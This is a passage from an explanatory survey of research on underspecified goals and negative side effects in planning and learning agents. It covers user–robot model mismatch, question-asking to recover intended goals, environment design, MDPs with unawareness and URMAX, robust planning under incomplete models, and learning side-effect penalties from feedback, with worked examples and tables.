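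They describe several ways this can produce an underspecified goal. The user may not know which fluents the model has, or may misunderstand what one means, such as how small an object has to be to count as "small" in the model. A user who only types in a destination isn't forced to think about vases, unlike someone who has to write out what happens when a robot drives into one. Untrained users may also expect the planner to apply common sense, especially if they can give it instructions in ordinary English.

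They add that a learned model, like a handwritten one, can lack effects or fluents, and that a better goal would not help in that case.

But a learned model could also make planning safer. If it is meant for general use, it may have a very large vocabulary, with fluents for vases, oil and much else that the user never mentioned. A planner could then detect changes to these and try to avoid them. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise therefore want learning programs to record more of an action's effects than the ones relevant to a particular goal. They also propose monitors that track side effects during execution, unlike Shakey's, which checked only what the rest of the plan required.

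However, a large vocabulary would strain the planning methods. The storage experiments slowed sharply with only three times as many objects, all of them irrelevant. With thousands of fluents, most changes would be trivial, and a plan that minimised their number could still fail to avoid the important side effects, as the truck's plan did when it changed four fewer fluents but left both animals trapped.

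One alternative discussed in the paper, which needs no fluent for the harm, is for the planner to produce several different plans and let the user choose between them. A user who knows that the truck leaks could pick the route away from the beaver, even if the model does not represent oil. This takes human effort that isn't always available, and it works only if the user can tell from the plan what the truck will do.

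## The tea-making robot: when the user's list of actions differs from the robot's

The person who gives a robot its orders often didn't write its model. They may think the robot can do things it can't, or not know about things it can do, and the goal they write depends on those beliefs. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that most research on badly stated objectives overlooks this. That research concentrates on reward functions, which people find hard to write. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead use classical planning, where a goal is just a list of facts, and find that the problem remains.

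### Tea, a ladder and the nearest leaves

In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user expects it to fetch a ladder, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. But the robot can't climb ladders, and its shortest plan uses some poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user gets bad tea, even though the robot achieves the stated goal, {tea made}.

Let G_H be the stated goal, G* the intended goal and I_R the robot's start state. Let γ_R(I_R, π) be the state that plan π leads to according to the robot's own action descriptions. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan π satisfies:

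γ_R(I_R, π) ⊇ G_H but γ_R(I_R, π) ⊉ G*

A goal is misaligned if the robot has a plan that achieves everything the user wrote but not everything the user wanted. One such plan is enough, whether or not the robot would choose it. The definition uses the robot's model, not the user's, so the same goal can be misaligned for one robot but not for another.

### Why "is that all you want?" doesn't help

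The robot could ask whether the user is sure they only want tea. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect this to fail, because the conditions a user leaves out depend on what they think is possible as well as what they forget. Nobody asking for tea adds that it should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. The robot would do better to ask about one fact at a time, such as whether the user would mind tea made without water. People can recognise a condition they care about even if they would never have listed it.

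The robot still has to know which facts to ask about. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user has also supplied a plan, π_H, such as the one with the ladder. They also assume that the robot has a copy of the user's model, meaning the actions the user thinks it has and the state the user thinks it starts in. The robot can't carry out π_H, but it can simulate π_H in the user's model. The result, S, is the final state that the user expects. It might include "leaves good", "made with water", "ladder by cupboard" and "ladder used". If the plan would give the user what they want in their own model, then:

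G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S

So every unstated condition is somewhere in S, including any that the user would never have thought to mention.

### Choosing the questions

The algorithm has four steps:

1. If the robot can't achieve the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can achieve every fact in S, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it ranks the facts in S that the user didn't state and asks about them in turn.
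4. If the user cares about a fact, the robot adds it to the goal, and gives up if it can't achieve the enlarged goal. If the user doesn't care, the robot drops the fact and checks whether it can achieve everything still on the list.

In the tea example, "ladder used" is the only fact in S that the robot can't achieve. Once the user says the ladder doesn't matter, the robot plans for everything else, including the good leaves.

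The algorithm always finds an acceptable plan if one exists, because at worst it asks about every candidate. But deciding whether a given number of questions is enough is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Ordinary planning is already this hard. The proof takes any planning problem and adds a user who wrongly believes that the robot has a single action that achieves the whole goal. The user's plan consists only of that action, which doesn't help the robot, so the robot still has to solve the original problem.

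The ranking favours facts that would explain why the user's plan is as long as it is. The estimated probability that the user wants fact f is:

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ e^(−β × |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the steps in a plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. The constant β, set to 1 in the experiments, represents how reliably the user picks short plans. Suppose π_H takes five steps, but the user knows making tea with the poor leaves takes two. Adding "leaves good" to the goal makes all five steps necessary, so the difference in length between π_H and π_f is 0 and the weight is 1. Adding "made with water" still allows the two-step plan, so the difference is 3 and the weight is e⁻³, or about 0.05, even though the user wants water.

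This helps if the user knew about the poor leaves and forgot to exclude them. If the user didn't know about them, the ladder plan may be the shortest plan for any tea in their model. Every fact in S then has a difference of 0, and the ranking doesn't show which ones the user cares about. So the estimate is least useful when the user specified the wrong goal because they didn't know about one of the robot's options. The robot can still reach the right answer, but it may need to ask more questions.

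In ten runs of the tea example, the algorithm asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight. This is hardly better than chance. The robot stops asking questions once it has asked about the ladder, which would take an average of 4.5 questions if it asked about the eight facts in random order.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the algorithm on 25 planning-competition problems. They removed one random fact from each goal and simulated a mistaken user by deleting random preconditions and delete effects from the action descriptions.

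| Domain | Possible questions | Problems needing none | Average questions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rover | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve the whole expected state and asked no questions. In the other 12, it asked between 28 and 95 per cent of the possible questions. Few users would put up with being asked 29 questions about one errand.

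The simulated users also all erred by being too optimistic, because deleting preconditions and delete effects can't cause any other kind of error. Any plan that works for the robot therefore also works in the user's model, and every user knew about everything the robot could do.

### The robot that can fly

A user can also make the opposite mistake and leave out an action that the robot can take. For example, a user who thinks a garden robot can only walk might tell it to fetch a parcel from the gate without stepping on the flower bed. Walking round the bed takes two actions each way, and walking across it takes one. The robot can also fly over the bed in one action, but the downwash from its rotors flattens the flowers.

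| Action | Adds | Deletes | User's list | Robot's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk half-way round the bed | New position | Old position | Yes | Yes |
| Walk across the bed | New position | Old position, bed untrodden, flowers upright | Yes | Yes |
| Pick up the parcel | Has parcel | Parcel at gate | Yes | Yes |
| Fly over the bed | New position | Old position, flowers upright | No | Yes |

The robot starts at the door, with the bed untrodden and the flowers upright. The stated goal is {at door, has parcel, bed untrodden}. The intended goal also contains "flowers upright".

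In the user's model, the only action that flattens the flowers is walking across the bed, which also makes "bed untrodden" false. Any plan that leaves the bed untrodden therefore leaves the flowers upright, so the user had no reason to ask for both. But the robot can also fly, which flattens the flowers without treading on the bed. Its shortest plan is ⟨fly, pick up, fly⟩, which takes three actions, while walking round the bed takes five. This plan meets the stated goal but ruins the flowers. The goal would have been adequate for a robot that could only walk, just as the vacuum cleaner's goal caused no trouble until that robot could dump dirt.

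The stated goal is underspecified because the user's model doesn't include flying as an action. The robot's model isn't missing an effect, since it describes flying correctly and the planner predicted the damage.

Simulating the user's plan works better than asking "is that all you want?", because the user would honestly answer yes. The user expects the robot to walk round the flower bed, and nothing in that plan deletes "flowers upright", so the fact is still true in the expected final state. The robot can achieve that whole state by walking, so it does that without asking the user anything. The same procedure would protect washing on a line beside the bed, even if the user never thought about the washing. The convention that facts stay unchanged unless an action mentions them helps here, because it makes everything the user's plan leaves alone a candidate for protection.

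If the side path is flooded and the user doesn't know, the robot can't achieve the expected state. It then asks about the flowers, learns that they matter and reports that it has no acceptable plan.

This protection covers only facts that are true when the plan ends. To protect something that should stay false, such as "greenhouse on fire", the designer has to add a fluent for its negation. Mechergui and Sreedharan explain how to do this, and note that designers can also use extra fluents to record what happens while the plan runs.

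### Taking away the hose

A designer can also change the robot's surroundings so that the difference between the two lists matters less. In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who tells a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The user expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot sprays the lamps along with the plants, the hot glass shatters, and the sparks start a fire.

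Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence as the set of facts that are true in either the final state the user expects or the one the robot actually reaches, but not in both. The designer may not know which plan the user has in mind, so they calculate the largest and smallest divergence over all pairs of plans, one from the user's model and one from the robot's. The design problem is to find the cheapest changes to the surroundings that bring both figures below chosen limits.

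Their algorithm tries single changes first, then pairs, and so on. At each stage, a planner looks for changes that would let some user plan and some robot plan end in exactly the same state. The algorithm then checks the largest divergence that remains. On the test problems, it took about 4 seconds to 2 minutes, compared with 18 seconds to nearly 8 minutes for a naive search.

Moving the hose further away would make the robot more likely to use the pail. But it wouldn't reduce the largest divergence, because the robot would still have some plan, even a roundabout one, that involves fetching the hose. To reduce that divergence, the designer would have to remove the hose. The robot's options would then match the user's list, but it couldn't use the hose for jobs where it would be useful. Sikes and colleagues acknowledge that following their bounds can lead to more changes than necessary. Putting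 covers on the lamps, which they also suggest, would prevent the fire and leave the hose available.

Modest changes of this kind are common. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of Amazon, which covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare for its robots.

### When no reward suits both models

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend their account to agents that maximise rewards when the results of actions can depend on chance. They now represent what the user wants as a set of expectations, each written as a triple ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and k is a number from 0 to 1. The triple constrains how often the agent visits the states in S_e, with later visits counting for less. For the garden robot, ⟨flowers flat, =, 0⟩ means that it must never flatten the flowers, and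 ⟨parcel delivered, >, 0⟩ means that it must deliver the parcel.

A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the user thinks the agent might adopt under it meets all these expectations in the user's model. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that for some pairs of models, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

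The proof uses an agent with two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can't act after pressing either. The left switch is the unsafe one, but the user thinks it is safe. The user will therefore accept a reward only if it scores pressing the left switch above pressing the right one. An agent that maximises this reward presses the left switch and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right switch would work, but the user would reject it because they think that switch leads to the unsafe state. No reward suits both models, even though the agent could have reached the safe state with one press.

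The example depends on the framework rewarding the agent for taking particular actions in particular states. The agent takes no action in an end state, so the user can reward only the two presses. If the user could reward arriving in the safe state, one reward would suit both models. The user would expect the agent to press the left switch, and the agent would press the right one, but it would still reach the safe state.

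Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the idea of a "true" reward function no longer makes sense, and that methods for recovering one can't work in general. The theorem shows that such a reward need not exist. But the example mainly shows the danger of rewarding actions, since a reward for an action depends on what the user believes that action does. The textbook's advice to reward a clean floor rather than the act of cleaning avoids much of this problem.

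The flying robot is not an example of the theorem, because a goal that includes "flowers upright" would look sufficient to the user and would work for the robot, even though the user has no reason to write it.

The 2024 method also recovers conditions that users omit because they think a bad state, such as the robot jumping onto a table, is impossible. The user may want the robot to avoid any state that no optimal policy in the user's model visits, and to reach any state that every such policy visits. The robot looks for a policy that satisfies all these possible wishes. If it can't find one, it asks the user about the wishes that prevent it from doing so.

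Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in grid worlds of up to 12 × 12 squares. One type of world had a moving walkway that the user didn't know about, the same kind of mistake as not knowing that a robot can fly. The method asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the world, and took less than four minutes. They compared it with a modified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. That version broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, but it couldn't ask questions, which gave the new method an advantage.

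### Guessing the user's model

All of these methods give the robot a copy of the user's model, which a real robot would have to guess. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) found no clear metric for how far people's beliefs about a robot differ from its capabilities, and proposed a score for the part of this mismatch that concerns how the robot learns.

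*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) requires only a set of models that the user might have. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and see no need to ask for either. Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every successful route passes through it. They assume that any unstated subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's own model. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the possible models, works out which combinations it can achieve, and plans its questions so that it expects to ask as few as possible.

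On 8 × 8 grids, this took about 3.2 questions on average. Asking about every bottleneck took about 11.6 in three of the four types of world and 3.2 in the other. Tulli and colleagues had not yet tried the method with real users. They point out that an agent could always start from every possible user model. However, almost every state is a bottleneck in some such model, so an agent that knew nothing about its user would have to treat nearly every state as a possible subgoal.

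*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) applies the 2023 definition to language models. In one example, a user asks a bank chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

The researchers gave four open-weight language models the user's and robot's planning models, the user's plan and part of the goal, and asked for the full goal. None asked a question first, but the researchers had prompted them directly for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told three of them to ask questions, and a fifth language model played the user. The results were mixed. With one pair of prompts, Gemma's share of completely correct answers in Blocksworld rose from 13 to 42 per cent, while Qwen's share in the Rovers domain fell from 52 to 37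 per cent. More of both models' answers also included facts that weren't part of the goal. The simulated user often listed the goals outright, so some of the gains may come from copying rather than inference.

### When the user has no word for it

All of these methods except the score for beliefs about learning assume that the user and the robot describe the world in the same terms. Suppose the garden robot's user has a model that records whether anyone has trodden on the bed but not the condition of the flowers. The expected final state then doesn't include their condition, so "flowers upright" is not a candidate. The robot can achieve every fact in that state by flying, so it flies without asking.

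In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan say that existing methods make this assumption easy to relax. They say their framework still applies if each robot state corresponds to one of the user's states, even if several robot states share the same one. But in the garden, "untrodden, flowers upright" and "untrodden, flowers flat" both correspond to the user's single state "untrodden", so the robot treats them as equally acceptable. If instead the robot lacks a fluent for the flowers, it can't ask about them, even though the user could have answered immediately.

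## Machines that know their list of actions is incomplete

The garden robot couldn't ask about flowers that its model left out, but its designer could still have told it that the model had gaps, as nearly every model does. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider gaps inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, whether a person writes the model or a program learns it. Circumscription has a program conjecture that nothing is missing, but other researchers have designed agents that allow for actions nobody listed, for effects that a designer only suspects, and for side effects that appear once the agent is at work.

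### An action for finding actions

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world where results can depend on chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each result of each action in each state, and a reward for each result. A learning agent may start without knowing the probabilities or the rewards, but it normally knows the whole action set. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that assumption.

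Their agent starts out knowing some of its actions, plus an extra one called "explore". Exploring doesn't change the state, but it may reveal an action the agent didn't know it had, which it can then try. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt to explore in a state succeeds, given that j actions remain to be found there and the earlier attempts all failed.

The agent has to allow for the possibility that its list of actions is incomplete, and decide how long to search for others. If it did not allow for this, it would never explore, and the hidden actions would make no difference to what it did.

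Whether the discovery probability rises, falls or stays the same depends on what the agent is looking for. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so their chances improve. Each failed attempt to prove a theorem gives more reason to think that no proof exists, so the chances get worse. Testing random entries from a fixed list gives the same chance every time.

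### How long to keep looking

Suppose there is only one state, and the agent knows one action, which earns r₁ per step. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action earns more, r₂. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, the chance of discovering it on try t is 1/(t + 1)², so 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance of failing every time is:

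(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This follows from splitting each factor into two fractions. The product becomes (1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) and so on, and everything cancels except the first fraction and the last. The result is about 0.545 after 10 tries and 0.505 after 100, and it never drops below 1/2. However long the agent explores, the better action has at least a 1/2 chance of staying hidden, so the agent can't expect to earn more than (r₁ + r₂)/2.

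Suppose the chance of success on try t is 1/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 on the first try, then 1/3, then 1/4. The chance of failing on all of the first t tries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t + 1). This is 1 per cent after 99 tries, and it keeps falling towards zero.

In both cases each new try is less promising than the last. The difference lies in what the chances add up to. Let Ψ(T) be the sum of D(1, t) over the first T tries. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never reaches 0.65, whereas 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Halpern and colleagues prove that this sum determines what an agent can learn when a hidden action would improve its reward:

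- If Ψ(T) never exceeds some finite limit, and no single try is certain to succeed, then no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal reward.
- If Ψ(T) grows without limit, an algorithm can eventually get there.
- It can do so in polynomial time exactly when Ψ(T) ≥ m₁ ln T + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂.

The first result holds even if the agent knows how many states and actions there are and what the highest reward is. (If there is only one state, the sum for that result uses the actual number of hidden actions instead of 1.)

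The logarithm comes from the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), which implies that the chance of failing T times in a row is at most e^(−Ψ(T)). If Ψ(T) grows like m₁ ln T, this bound is roughly T^(−m₁), so the number of tries needed to reduce the chance of failure to δ is a power of 1/δ. If Ψ(T) grows only like ln(ln T), the number of tries is exponential in 1/δ.

The table shows how many tries an agent needs to find one hidden action. With the discovery probability in the third row, the chance of failing t times in a row is 1/(1 + ln(t + 1)).

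| Chance of discovery on try t | To be 90 per cent sure | To be 95 per cent sure | To be 99 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Falls slightly faster than 1/(t + 1) | About 8,100 | About 178 million | About 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Never | Never | Never |

An agent that has failed a hundred times may be in the situation in the last row, or there may be nothing for it to find.

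### The URMAX algorithm

The positive results come from an algorithm called URMAX. It extends RMAX, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm for agents that know their actions but not what the actions do. RMAX starts by assuming that every unfamiliar action earns the highest possible reward. An agent that plans on this assumption either does nearly as well as possible or tries something unfamiliar. Once it has tried an action K₁ times in a state, it replaces the assumption with the results it observed.

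URMAX also sets a quota for exploring. In each state, the agent explores K₀ times, where K₀ is the smallest number that satisfies:

Ψ(K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

N is the number of states, and δ is the acceptable chance that the whole procedure fails. If a state still has a hidden action, the agent fails to find one in K₀ tries with probability at most δ/4N. Over all N states, these probabilities add up to at most δ/4. With ten states, δ = 0.1 and a discovery probability of 1/(t + 1), K₀ is 609. After K₀ tries in a state, the algorithm sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent stops exploring in that state.

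If the agent doesn't know the number of states or actions or the highest reward, it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. Between rounds of experiments, it follows its best policy for long enough that the next round will hardly affect its average reward. This process never ends. The agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible, but there may be no way to tell when it does. In effect, it treats its list of actions as complete only between rounds.

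All of this depends on D, which somebody has to specify. This is easy if the agent explores by picking random entries from a finite list. It is much harder to estimate how likely a household robot is to discover, on its fiftieth attempt, that a screwdriver can open a can of paint.

Halpern and colleagues also assume that having more hidden actions never makes it harder to find one, and they give an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose the actions are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown maximum, and the chance of discovery on try t is 1/(t + j) when j actions are hidden. With 900 actions hidden, an agent would have a 90 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures are no reason to think it has found everything. But if it knew that there were at most ten actions in total, 90 tries would be enough to reduce the chance of overlooking the remaining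 ones to 10 per cent.

They think it would be strange for discovery to become harder as the number of hidden actions rises. That would be strange if the search space were fixed, but an agent may not know what kind of environment it is in, and an environment with more useful actions may also have far more useless ones to search through. A house, for example, has more of both than a tic-tac-toe board.

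### A robot that learned to walk backwards

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied the method to a humanoid robot learning to walk. The robot's list included every motor command, but the robot didn't know which sequences of commands were useful, much like the designer who could print all 4⁵⁰ sequences but couldn't tell what they would do. An action counted as useful if it changed the robot's state without destroying the robot or making it lose control.

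The robot was a simulated DARwIn-OP, a commercial model about 45 centimetres tall with 20 joints. It had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away. Each action was a sequence of up to four poses lasting about half a second in total. Each of six leg joints could take three positions, so there were (3⁶)⁴, or about 282 billion, sequences of four poses. The researchers ran each version of the search once, for 24 hours.

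| Search method | Potential actions | Useful actions found | Best average reward (metres per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two positions per joint | 17 million | 131 | 0.043 |
| Random, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 0.068 |
| With hints from an expert | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 0.084 |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling over. The best was walking backwards, with a top speed of 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this model. For comparison, a program that tried random sequences never got further than 0.34 metres before falling. Another program, which looked for a single useful action to repeat, found one stable gait, at about 0.006 metres per second.

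These results are encouraging for a robot that started with only the ability to sit down or, in the version with hints, to sit down and stand up. However, one run of each version isn't much evidence about which search works best. Rong and colleagues write that a finer choice of positions led to more useful actions, but their own figures show a fall from 131 to 89.

The expert's hints included the directions in which some joints should move, and the observation that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. According to the theory, if a teacher's hints keep the chance of discovery above some fixed level, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of potential ones. But bad hints made the robot do worse than random search.

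"Useful" here means useful to the robot. The state is 23 numbers that give the robot's position and joint angles. If there had been a vase in the arena, a gait that kicked it over would still have counted as useful as long as the robot stayed on its feet.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a model

An agent can find missing actions by exploring. If a designer suspects instead that the description of a listed action is incomplete, they can mark the doubtful part. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets designers annotate an action with possible preconditions and effects. Each annotation has a probability of being correct, which is 1/2 if the designer doesn't give one. K annotations produce 2ᴷ complete models, called completions. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal.

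Suppose the child lock on the washing machine is on and the laundry robot can't release it. The designer is unsure about three things: whether the lock stops the machine from running, whether washing by hand gets the shirt clean, and whether the red dye runs in the machine. The robot's plan is to run the machine with the shirt and the sheets in it and then wash the shirt by hand. If the machine doesn't run, that step has no effect and the robot goes on to the next one. There are 2³ = 8 completions:

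| Lock stops the machine | Hand-washing works | Dye runs | Shirt clean | Sheets white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The shirt comes out clean in six of the eight cases, so the plan's robustness for the goal {shirt clean} is 3/4, the same score as in an abstract example by Nguyen and colleagues. Using only the machine or only washing by hand would score 1/2. If the designer is 90 per cent sure of the doubtful precondition (here, that the lock stops the machine), the original plan's score falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

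The third annotation doesn't affect these scores, because the goal doesn't mention the sheets. With the goal {shirt clean, sheets white}, the plan succeeds in only four completions and scores 1/2. Washing by hand also scores 1/2 and can't turn the sheets pink, so the machine no longer offers any advantage. Adding "sheets white" to the goal didn't change the plan when the designer hadn't thought of the dye, but it does here because the designer has recorded the dye as a possibility.

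An annotation differs from a random fault because if the lock stops the machine once, it will stop it every time. So running the machine again doesn't improve the plan, but trying a different method does. In one of the experiments, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks, and there was a 0.7 probability that all the robots from a given manufacturer shared a fault that prevented this. A plan that uses robots from k manufacturers therefore works with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five.

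To find such plans, the researchers turned each annotation into a hidden fact, which is either true or false throughout. An existing planner then looked for a single sequence of actions that would work with the required probability, without observing them. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.4. The longer plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, because the planner ignored the cost of actions.

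The translation also has to cover every combination of an action's annotations, so ten annotations on one action produce 1,024 cases. On a satellite problem with five doubtful materials, the planner failed to find a plan with 0.7 robustness within 15 minutes, although one existed.

Some methods for incomplete models set a much lower standard. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, use the same kind of annotations to infer another agent's goal. They note that most planners for incomplete models accept a plan if it works under the most optimistic assumptions, that no possible precondition matters and no possible harm occurs. Running the mixed wash would pass that test even if the goal included white sheets.

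A plan could have a robustness score of 1 and still fail, because the method assumes that one of the completions matches the real world. A designer who doesn't know that dye can run won't annotate that effect, and annotations can't represent an action that nobody listed or a fluent that the model lacks.

### Learning that the rug matters

If nobody suspects a side effect, the agent can learn about it only after it starts work. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a way to do this, and a longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), compares several kinds of feedback. Their main example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model accurately predicts how long each route takes but doesn't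 include the effect of pushing the box over a rug, so the robot takes the shortest route and dirties the rug.

The agent keeps its original model and adds a second reward function, which represents the penalty for side effects. It doesn't know this function at first, so it learns it in three steps:

1. It collects feedback about the side effects of particular actions in particular states.
2. It trains a statistical model to predict the penalty in situations for which it has no feedback.
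3. It plans again, choosing the policy with the smallest predicted penalty among those that do well enough on the main task.

"Well enough" depends on the slack, which is the most the agent may lose on its main task to avoid side effects. Suppose the robot's quickest route crosses the rug and takes 20 seconds, while going round the rug takes at least 23. With a slack of 3 seconds the robot goes round the rug, but with a slack of 2 seconds it crosses it.

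To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the researchers solve the task normally, solve it again with every harmful action disabled, and take the difference. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second version has no solution and the user has to choose a slack. Slack has the same units as the main task, so the user can allow a few extra seconds without deciding how many seconds a clean rug is worth. However, the agent will use all of its slack even if this reduces the penalty only slightly.

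| Feedback | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every action with a side effect | Mild and severe effects look the same |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent doesn't learn about mild ones |
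| Corrections | A person watches, stops the agent and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | A person shows how to do the task | The agent learns nothing about states that the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | The agent tries random actions 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time | The agent may do damage while learning |

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds, one with the box and one with a car that could splash pedestrians if it drove through puddles too fast. Learning from corrections took the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval reduced them less, and demonstrations did not always help much, even when there were more of them. All three rates of exploration worked about equally well, probably because the agent stayed close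 to its usual route, where knowing about side effects matters most. Avoiding side effects only slightly worsened the agent's performance on its main task.

Some tests used as many as 7,000 queries, far more than anyone would answer about something as minor as a rug. Strict approval also worked less well when side effects were unavoidable, because the agent couldn't tell which surface it would damage least.

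As with handwritten models, the biggest limitation is that the state may lack a fluent the agent needs. When the researchers removed the type of surface from the state, the box-pushing agent could base its predictions only on whether it was pushing the box. Pushing was then penalised only some of the time, for no reason the agent could detect, and it performed worse.

The person can sometimes solve this problem by moving the rug. In the researchers' second method, the agent shows some of the routes it would take, and a person works out the damage and considers changes to the room. They choose the change with the largest value of:

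reduction in penalty − cost of making the change

If the agent then can't complete its task within the slack, the person undoes the change and tries another. This works even if the agent has no fluent for dirt, because only the person needs to know about it. It can also help when the rug covers the whole floor, if someone is willing to remove the rug.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends learning from feedback to teams, where several agents acting together can cause side effects. The method again allows a limited loss on the team's assigned tasks. In two test domains, agents that learned jointly avoided side effects better than agents that didn't collaborate.

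### The price of finding out

URMAX assumes that exploring doesn't change the state. This is reasonable if exploring means thinking about a chess position, but a robot may have to explore by doing things. In the earlier example with ten states, the agent explores 609 times in each, or 6,090 times in total. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing permanent damage, the chance of avoiding it every time is 0.999⁶⁰⁹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

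After discovering an action, the agent also has to learn what it does. The formula for K₁, the number of times it must try each action in each state, includes the term (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T is how long a policy takes to reach its average reward, R is the highest reward, and ε is the acceptable error. Even with ten states, T = 1, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this term comes to 400³, or 64 million trials. The bound is set generously to make the proof work, and a practical program would need far fewer trials, but a single trial of an action like dropping a mug down the stairwell would already do the damage.

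The guarantee is also useless in a world with a disaster that the agent can't undo. Halpern and colleagues define the value of a policy as its average reward from the worst possible starting state. Suppose a garden contains a pond, and a robot that drives into it can never get out or earn any more reward. Every policy has a value of zero, because the worst starting state is in the pond, so driving straight into the pond counts as no worse than any other policy. URMAX would probably drive in, since it assumes that unfamiliar actions earn the highest reward until it has tried them.

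The paper on learning side effects from feedback limits its method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Where exploring is dangerous, it recommends using a simulator or asking people. Neither helps with a side effect that nobody involved knows about, such as red dye running in the wash.

Some effects will therefore be discovered only when somebody tries the action for real. Trying it on something replaceable, such as an old pillowcase instead of the good sheets, can limit the damage. But the agent or its owner has to know what is replaceable, and the precaution doesn't help if the action harms something that nobody thought was involved.

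An agent can also stop exploring early. Suppose each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent damage, and the chance of discovering a hidden action on try t is 1/(t + 1)². From the 31st try onwards, the agent is more likely to cause damage than to discover the action. Whether it should stop sooner depends on how bad the damage would be and how much the hidden action is worth, and the agent may not know either before it finds the action.

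## Language-model agents with a command line

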